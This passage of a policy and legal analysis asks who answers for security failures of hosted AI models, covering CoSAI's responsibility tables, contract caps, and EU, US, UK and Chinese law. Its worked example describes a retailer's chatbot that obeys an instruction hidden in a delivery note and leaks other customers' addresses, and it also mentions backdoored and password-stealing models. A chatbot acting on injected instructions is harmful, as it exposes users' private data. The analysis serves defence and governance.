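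These tables also have no column for the operator of the serving software. The duty to refuse malicious models therefore appears in a role description but not among the 17 components. If the service loads a harmful pickle file, the retailer can cite that description to hold the host responsible, and the host can reply that the tables don't assign it the duty.

Elsewhere, CoSAI makes explicit exceptions to the rule. For highly autonomous agents, it gives the agent software's provider and the application developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. It also divides the text in a prompt by type and names an owner for each type. On a managed service, it lists the owner of retrieved documents as "shared", and these documents include a driver note that the chatbot fetches from the order database.

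### The retailer's leak, layer by layer

Suppose a stranger places an order and, in the notes for the driver, writes an instruction to look up other customers. When the stranger asks the chatbot about the delivery, it retrieves the order, follows the instruction in the note, and includes other customers' names and addresses in its answer.

| Layer | What failed | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
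| Business and usage | No rule limited the chatbot to one shopper's orders | The retailer's management |
| Information | Nobody had marked the addresses as private or the notes as untrusted | The retailer, though the retrieved text is "shared" |
| Application | The database connection could read every record, and nothing checked the note | The retailer's programmers |
| Platform | Tenant isolation held, but nobody filtered the prompt or the answer | The host, going by the serving role; the tables don't name it |
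| Model provider | The model obeyed the note, and its documentation gave no warning | The laboratory and the small company |

The retailer is rightly responsible for most of this, because its programmers could have set the database to release an order only after the shopper entered the order number and postcode. The hidden instruction might still have made the chatbot produce nonsense, but the chatbot could not have fetched a stranger's address.

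The host's responsibility is less clear. In its own version of this case, CoSAI makes the platform accountable for measures such as tenant isolation, which worked here. If the host has no other duty, it is not responsible for the disclosure. But the serving role also includes monitoring outputs to prevent unintended disclosures. A filter should easily catch an answer containing 50 home addresses, even if it isn't tailored to the retailer's business. The host and the retailer should have agreed beforehand who would run that filter.

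CoSAI counts anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, so the original developer and the modifier share responsibility for the model layer. Running the same attacks on the original and modified models can help determine each party's share.

### When the developer has disappeared

Now suppose that the small company published its model under a pseudonym and has since deleted its account, and that the laboratory has closed. The managed service still runs the model files.

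| The developer's duty | Who could take it over | Who has to on a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Document weaknesses | The host or the customer, by testing | The customer, as part of evaluating the model |
| Filter requests and answers | The host or the customer | The host for "basic guardrails", the customer for the rest |
| Receive reports and warn users | The hub or the host | Nobody |
| Repair the model's behaviour | Anyone with the weights, the skill and the money | Nobody |

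If the model provider is gone, nobody is responsible for the last two duties. CoSAI asks the model provider to publish and maintain vulnerability disclosures but names no substitute. A researcher who finds a new prompt injection that works on the model has nobody to report it to, so each customer may learn about it separately, after an attack.

When a customer rents compute, CoSAI nominally makes them completely responsible for the model's safety, but this doesn't help a customer with no machine-learning staff. None of CoSAI's four operating models describes a public hub, which only distributes files.

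A host could close much of this gap without retraining any models. It could accept vulnerability reports about every model it runs and warn the customers who use an affected one. It could also label models whose developers no longer respond as "unmaintained", since customers may not currently know that the developer has gone. If nobody can repair a serious weakness, the host could set a date for withdrawing the model. Customers would lose some useful old models, but they would have time to find replacements.

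### What contracts promise

CoSAI says its framework leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and companies' own policies. It recommends that customers add the responsibility tables to their contracts with suppliers, and suggests a committee with an executive sponsor and a leader for each of the five layers. A bank can do this, but a small business such as a furniture shop probably doesn't have six people for the committee, and it accepts a cloud company's standard terms without negotiating them.

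A customer may also have to read several sets of terms. AWS tells customers who use or fine-tune another company's model to check both the service provider's terms and the model provider's. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* argues that a platform should pass the model provider's obligations on to its customers in plain language. Customers would then learn from the platform if the model provider's licence forbids some use, although the platform can pass on such restrictions without offering any protection.

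Contracts are most specific about things the host fully controls, such as what it does with customers' data. According to Curry and Beanish, Google promises not to train its models on customers' data without permission and to keep prompts no longer than is reasonably necessary to produce the answer, although it may log some of them to monitor for abuse. A customer could hold Google to these promises.

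Promises about a model's behaviour are much weaker. Many developers of open-weight models use common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which offer the work "as is" and disclaim warranties (promises that a product will work as described). CoSAI makes the laboratory accountable for its model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but under such a licence the laboratory has promised the retailer nothing. Losing the developer therefore changes the retailer's position less in this respect than it seems to.

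An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's costs if someone else sues them. Suggs and Venables (2023) announced Google's indemnity for generative AI and presented it as part of shared fate. Such indemnities mainly concern copyright, for example claims that a model reproduced an artist's work. They are much less likely to cover a claim from a shopper whose address has leaked. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, interprets AWS's terms as placing the legal burden for model outputs on Bedrock customers, but warns that exceptions and AWS's own indemnities could change this in practice.

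Finally, cloud contracts commonly cap what the provider has to pay, often at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. If the loss is *L* and the cap is *F*, a provider that is at fault pays at most the smaller of the two:

min(*L*, *F*).

The retailer spends $40 a day on its chatbot, or $14,600 a year. If a flaw in the host's inference server exposed the data of 20,000 customers, and informing and helping them cost $5 each, the loss would be $100,000. With liability capped at 12 months of fees, the host would pay at most $14,600, less than 15% of the loss. Because the cap depends on the retailer's spending rather than on how many people's data it holds, retailers that spend little but have many customers are the least protected.

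The same flaw could affect 10,000 similar retailers, whose losses would total $1 billion. The host would owe at most $146 million of that, so the retailers would bear most of the loss even though they could not have seen or fixed the flaw.

### Who should pay for a flaw that affects everyone?

An Oracle security executive writes that when a customer chooses a model to run on rented infrastructure, the customer, rather than the cloud provider, is generally responsible for the model's security flaws. Oracle rents out machines, so it benefits from this view. The provider must still secure the platform, the isolation between tenants and the baseline controls. For finished applications, Oracle makes the vendor responsible for the model as well.

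The argument is strong for rented compute. The provider doesn't normally look at what its customers run, and making it liable for their models would give it a reason to start. The argument is weaker for a managed service, because the host chose which models to put in its catalogue, had the chance to test them, and may feature some of them on its front page.

The opposing view is that the host should bear more of the risk because it earns money from every request, sees the most traffic and can act at the lowest cost. Suppose each of 10,000 customers loses an average of $200 a year to prompt injections, and a good filter would prevent half of those losses. It isn't worth it for a customer to spend $500 a year running a filter to save $100. The host could run one for everyone for $100,000 and prevent $1 million in losses.

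In general, let *D* be the average loss per customer, *r* the share that the filter prevents, *m* the number of customers and *K* the host's cost. If the host bears a share *s* of the losses, the filter pays for itself when

*s* × *m* × *r* × *D* > *K*.

With these numbers, *s* has to exceed 10%. If contracts leave all losses with customers, the host saves nothing by running the filter, and each customer sensibly decides not to buy one. The host might still run it to protect its reputation or to sell it as an extra. But leaving the duty with customers can mean that nobody runs a filter, even when it is clearly worthwhile.

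Others would make the developer responsible, because retraining addresses the cause while filters and permissions only limit the damage. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, unless it lets someone else do so. Anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model, but few customers have it. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from the retailer and may not know where the model runs. Full liability might persuade such developers to stop publishing models, and it would have no effect on those who are anonymous or bankrupt.

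| Party | Cost of prevention | Information | Ability to repair | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | High in total, because each repeats the work | Knows its data and purpose, but not other tenants | Can restrict access, rarely the model | Strong, since shoppers complain to it |
| Host | Low per customer | Sees files and traffic across customers, as far as contracts allow | Can fix shared software, add filters and withdraw models | Weak above the liability cap |
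| Developer | One retraining can help everyone, but it is expensive | Knows the training, seldom the use | Can change the behaviour | Stronger for paid models than free ones |

No party does best on every test, so it makes more sense to divide the risk by type of flaw. The host should bear losses from its own serving software and from failed isolation between tenants, because customers can neither detect nor prevent these. The standard liability cap is hard to justify for these losses. The retailer should bear losses from database access it had no reason to grant. A developer that knew about a serious weakness and hid it should pay for the resulting losses, if it can be traced.

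The difficult case is a previously unknown injection that works on a popular model. The host could spread the cost like an insurer. In the example above, the average loss of $200 would add about 1.4% to the retailer's yearly bill. But customers with full cover might take less care over what their chatbots can read, so each should still pay the first part of any loss. Hosts might also respond by dropping models from small developers. More customers would then depend on the same few models, and the next shared weakness would do more damage.

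It is better to hold hosts liable for weaknesses that a reasonable test would have found than only for those they knew about, because the narrower standard would reward them for not testing. If a host's competitors routinely try public injection attacks on every model they sell and the host does not, it should be liable for the attacks that those tests would have caught.

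## What the law requires of hosts

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it does not bind the shopper whose address leaked, and a regulator can fine a host regardless of its contracts. But legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with websites, essential services or finished products in mind, so it can take some work to establish whether they cover a host.

Five EU laws matter most.

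| Law | When it covers a host | Main security duty | If the host fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | It releases a general-purpose model as its own | Protect the most powerful models and the machines they run on | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act | It stores material for other people | Accept reports of illegal material and act on them | Fines of up to 6% of turnover; claims for damages |
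| NIS2 Directive | It sells cloud or data-centre services, usually with at least 50 staff | Manage security risks and report serious incidents | For the most important companies, maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It sells software or hardware under its own name | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting; from December 2027, make and maintain secure products | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
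| Product Liability Directive | It makes a defective product or part of one | None directly | Compensation, which no contract can exclude |

### When a host answers for a model

Most of the AI Act's duties for models fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

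According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the model's provider. On this reading, Hugging Face isn't the provider of any model that other people upload to it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, but Slaughter and May, in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, expects them to guide enforcement.

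Under the AI Act guidelines, a host that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes enough computing. The threshold is a third of what was used to train the original model. If the laboratory used 10²⁵ operations, the small company would need to use about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to become a provider, and an ordinary fine-tune might use a few thousandths of that or less. The small company could therefore weaken the model's resistance to prompt injection without taking on any of a provider's duties under the Act, although it would count as a model provider under CoSAI's framework.

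The strongest security duty applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such risk. Article 55 requires providers to test these models by attacking them, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure adequately secure. Many developers rent that infrastructure. On Bedrock, AWS runs its copies of models in accounts that the developers can't access, so they can secure those copies only through AWS. The Act affects such a host through its contract with the developer, unless the host has also trained a model this large itself.

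Suppliers to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have another duty. A delivery chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, but if the retailer started using it to sort job applications, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system under the European Commission's *Article 25*. It would then need a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools and services, including the managed model service. The agreement would have to set out the information, technical access and other help the retailer will get.

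Article 25 exempts people who publish tools and components under an open-source licence, but not those who publish general-purpose models. The volunteers who maintain vLLM therefore wouldn't have to sign anything, but the laboratory would, even though it gives its model away. The retailer would probably struggle to get a signature from a small company that publishes under a pseudonym.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made these duties more specific but postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company will have to disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and most companies will presumably do so.

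### Why rules for content fit models badly

Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material that users store with it if the host doesn't know about the material, or removes it "expeditiously" after finding out. Governments can't order a host to search everything it stores. But every host, however small, must let people report illegal material electronically. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could tell from it that the material is illegal without detailed legal analysis. The host then has to reach a timely decision and explain any removal to the person who uploaded the material.

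This works well enough for a defamatory post, which anyone can read. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) argues that models are harder to moderate because they contain content and are also tools.

Illegal content in a model may be invisible to the hub that hosts it. Gorwa and Veale cite research in which GPT-J, an open-source language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt retrieves an illegal text, they think the hub is in much the same position as if it stored that text in a compressed file. A model can also produce content that appeared nowhere in its training data, such as a profile of a private person pieced together from scattered posts. The hub may have no way to discover this until people are using the model.

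In June 2022, Hugging Face faced the different problem of how to judge a model as a tool. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher, had trained a model called GPT-4chan on more than 130 million posts from an internet forum notorious for hate speech, then used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no content policy for this. Its chief executive first offered to leave the model up with warnings and without the one-click demonstration, but the company later blocked it altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

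Gorwa and Veale describe three ways to judge a tool: by what its maker intended, by what people have done with it, or by what they might do with it. They compare these to legal standards based on intent, knowledge and strict liability. The three approaches lead to very different judgments of the vulnerabilities in earlier sections.

- A pickle file that steals passwords is easy to classify, because its maker intended harm and the harmful part is in the file. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise the distribution of such programs when the distributor means them for computer crime.
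- A backdoored model may be just as malicious, but the person reporting it might be unable to show the trigger, and without that the host can't easily recognise anything illegal.
- A model that follows hidden instructions too readily is normally legal. Someone who reports it has found a security flaw, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require the host to do anything about it.
- Under the strictest standard, a hub would have to remove almost every capable model, since most of them could help someone do harm.

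The Act's heavier duties, such as assessing the risks of the whole service, start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, a software-sharing site far larger than the model hubs, claimed only 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Gorwa and Veale note that user counts understate the reach of hubs, because a few developers download a model and offer it to everyone else. The Commission has shown that it will apply the Act to AI services with very large audiences of their own. It designated ChatGPT in September 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026).

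Gorwa and Veale thought the draft AI Act they examined could instead treat a hub as a distributor, but warned that this would conflict with the exemption for hosts. The final Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, and a file of weights is only a model. A Hugging Face Space is a working application, which is much closer to a system, so the Act could treat Hugging Face differently for the Spaces it hosts than for the weights.

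### Rules for cloud companies and product makers

NIS2 is more straightforward because it explicitly covers cloud computing and data centres. Each member state writes it into national law, so details vary. A covered host must take proportionate measures, including controlling access, handling vulnerabilities and checking the security of its suppliers. It must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that.

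For cloud companies, an incident counts as significant if, among other things, a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of stored data. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably qualify. The host must also tell customers about a significant incident that is likely to affect its service to them. This duty doesn't cover a leak between tenants that the host finds and fixes before anyone is known to have exploited it, although the retailer most needed to be told in that case.

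The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that standalone cloud services generally fall outside it. A service can still be covered if a product needs it to work. NVIDIA's inference server is a product because NVIDIA releases it under its own name. A cloud company that runs the same server for its customers falls under NIS2 instead.

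Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. If NVIDIA learned of such an attack on one of its products, for example, it would have to report the flaw.

1. By nine on Tuesday, it would have to send an early warning.
2. By nine on Thursday, it would owe a full notification.
3. Once a fix or workaround was ready, it would have 14 days to send a final report, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

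Manufacturers submit the reports through a single website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which describes it in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a manufacturer must report an exploited flaw even in software it no longer supports, but doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

National authorities receive these reports, so a host that runs the faulty server won't necessarily see them. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but Jones warns in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the notice may arrive before the fix, partly because the engineers writing it are often also working on the repair. Jones works for Tanium, which sells software for finding and patching affected machines, but his point still applies to hosts, which would need to isolate the server until the fix arrives.

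The Cyber Resilience Act mostly doesn't apply to a hub because, according to the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself put that software on the market. This reasoning doesn't cover programs the hub sells under its own name.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and people can claim without proving that the maker was careless. A managed model service could be liable as the maker of a component if a product can't work without it. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. A shopper can claim if a faulty AI product deletes their wedding photos, but probably not if their address leaks, because a leak doesn't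 destroy the data. For the leak, they would have to rely on data-protection law.

### A malicious model left online for ten days

Suppose a medium-sized European hub stores models and also runs small applications for its users. A security researcher reports that one of the models steals passwords, and sends the file's hash and the address it contacts. Nobody at the hub reads the report for ten days. On the sixth day, the retailer's programmer loads the model on a laptop. The model's code steals the database password, and an attacker copies 20,000 customers' addresses. When someone at the hub finally reads the report, the model is removed within minutes.

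The hub's main legal problem is the Digital Services Act. Because the report was precise, the hub probably counts as knowing about the model from the day the report arrived, even though nobody opened it. The Act doesn't define "expeditiously" as a number of days. A court might compare the hub with others such as Hugging Face, which took down the remote-control malware within two days of Ali and Case's report. Ten days would look slow for a file that a specialist could check in an hour.

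Losing the exemption only removes a defence, so the retailer still needs grounds for a claim against the hub. It could sue for negligence under national law. It could also seek compensation under the Act for losses caused when a host breaks its duties, including the duty to decide on reports in time. The shoppers would find this harder because they never used the hub.

The retailer would also have to show that the delay caused the breach. If a careful hub would have removed the model within two days, the programmer couldn't have downloaded it on the sixth. If the court thinks a week was reasonable, the breach would have happened even without an unreasonable delay. Suppose people downloaded the model 36 times a day, the average rate for the malware that Ali and Case found. Of the 360 downloads over ten days, the hub's delay would account for 288 under a two-day standard and 108 under a seven-day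 standard.

The hub's scanner may already have marked the file "infected". The Act protects hosts that search voluntarily, but what they find can still count as knowledge. Since most scanner alerts are false, a court would have good reason not to treat an alert alone as knowledge. That reason would not apply to an alert that a member of staff had confirmed. The risk of liability could discourage the hub from scanning, which is a bad incentive for the law to create. A court could reduce this incentive by treating an unreviewed alert as a reason to check the file soon, and holding the hub liable only if it ignored the alert for an unreasonable time.

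| Law | Likely result for the hub | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Possible fine and claims for damages | How fast is "expeditiously"? |
| NIS2 | Covered, because it runs applications as a cloud service | Is a malicious upload an incident if the hub's own systems worked normally? |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably no duty | Does an application the hub supplied with the model count as its product? |
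| AI Act | Not the model's provider | Could a regulator order the model's removal under product-safety powers? |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably no claim, because a company can't use it and leaked addresses don't count | Would a shopper who suffered psychological harm have a claim? |

The retailer also has duties under data-protection law. It normally has to tell the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and tell shoppers if the risk to them is high. It might also have to explain why the password to its customer database was on a laptop used to open unknown models.

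If the retailer had instead loaded the model into a managed service, and the code had read another tenant's conversations, the host would be in a much worse legal position. NIS2 would clearly apply. The host would also be handling personal data on its customers' behalf, so it would owe them adequate security and prompt notice of the breach.

### The United States

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring companies that rent out computing to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* adds that these companies would also have had to report some transactions involving large AI models that could be used maliciously, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Violations would have carried penalties under an emergency-powers law.

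AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, which means it was not legally binding. The rule had also lost part of its legal basis that January, when President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that supported its requirement to report AI training. The identity checks rest on a separate executive order from January 2021, so a future administration could revive them more easily than the reporting requirement.

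The definition would have covered rented machines, on which customers can run software of their choice. It might not have covered a hub that only stores files or a service that sells access to a fixed model. Identity checks also do little against stolen keys. The group that Microsoft sued used the accounts of real customers, who would have passed the checks.

Heim and colleagues want to extend the record-keeping to American customers who train models at the largest scale. They point out that governments already make banks check identities and airlines keep passenger records. They concede that the scheme depends on other countries joining, because developers could otherwise move their work to countries with weaker rules.

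The best-known American law on hosting, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, mostly protects hosts. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the company had received complaints about the material. A US hub in the ten-day case would therefore have a strong defence against a claim that it should have removed the model sooner, while the European hub could lose its protection because of what it knew.

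The defence has limits, and courts haven't settled where they lie for AI. If the hub labelled the malicious file "ok", the label is the hub's own statement. A claim that a host failed to keep tenants apart has little to do with publishing. Managed services raise the hardest question. The law doesn't protect anyone who helped create the information, and the host's machines generate the answer, though the host might argue that the answer is somebody else's information because the developer supplied the model and the customer supplied the prompt. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling, that text an AI composes might not be protected.

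American regulators can also act against a host that promises good security and doesn't provide it. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, to set up a security programme after several breaches. A managed model service that made similar promises could face the same kind of order.

State laws on the most powerful AI models add few duties for hosts. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers a host only if the host also trains such models. An earlier California bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a model of that size, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the later law left out these requirements.

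### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's 2018 rules already require medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would strengthen those rules. As introduced, it has the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting stages as NIS2 and allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Jones, the latest source, reported around the start of November 2026 that the bill was still before the House of Lords.

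The Bill would also cover data centres for the first time. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the threshold as one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten for a centre that serves only its owner. A server with eight high-end AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt is enough for roughly 100 of them, and even a fairly small AI cloud could be covered. Microsoft has asked the government to exclude data centres that only support another regulated service, since a cloud company could otherwise have two sets of duties for one building.

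Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko cited incidents like the July intrusion at Hugging Face to support amendments on the powers of the AI Security Institute. The government resisted a separate proposal for a "kill switch", but on 19 October it put forward its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that ministers are considering how to collect reports of near misses. Such reports could be useful, since OpenAI received an alert about its agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

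China puts more responsibility on whoever runs the model. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, cover companies that offer such services to the public in China, including through a programming interface. They treat the provider as the producer of the model's output. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by methods such as retraining, and report it to the authorities. A host that serves another company's closed model might be unable to retrain it.

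China also has stricter rules on reporting software flaws. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. In December 2021 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Alibaba's engineers had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and told the program's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. Early reports can help a government warn hosts, but they also tell it about unrepaired flaws that its own hackers could use.

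### Would strict duties drive out small hubs?

Legal duties have fixed costs. Suppose a hub needs $500,000 a year for lawyers and staff who can review reports at any hour. That is about 24 cents for each of Hugging Face's 2.1 million repositories, but more than $31,000 for each of OpenMMLab's 16. A university or a group of volunteers would probably close its hub, and more people would then depend on Hugging Face. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the American identity proposal, notes that most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses.

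Users might also move to places that no regulator can reach. Gorwa and Veale's list of model marketplaces includes Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no known home country. A malicious model there might stay available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

European law already makes many allowances for size. NIS2 generally leaves out small companies, the Digital Services Act exempts them from most of its rules for online platforms, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Small hubs may also need less elaborate safeguards. For example, OpenMMLab's maintainers can review every contribution. However, a malicious model from a small hub harms a victim just as much as one from a large hub.

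The law could reasonably require every hub, however small, to have a working address for reports and the ability to stop downloads of a model while someone checks it. A hub with no staff at weekends could block a model automatically when it receives a detailed report with evidence. People might send false reports about a competitor's model, so the hub should notify the publisher immediately and ignore senders who have repeatedly been wrong. More expensive duties, such as scanning uploads in isolation or keeping reviewers on call, could begin at a certain number of monthly downloads. Download counts are easy to inflate, as the fake OpenAI repository showed, but a hub would have little reason to inflate its own if a higher count brought more duties.
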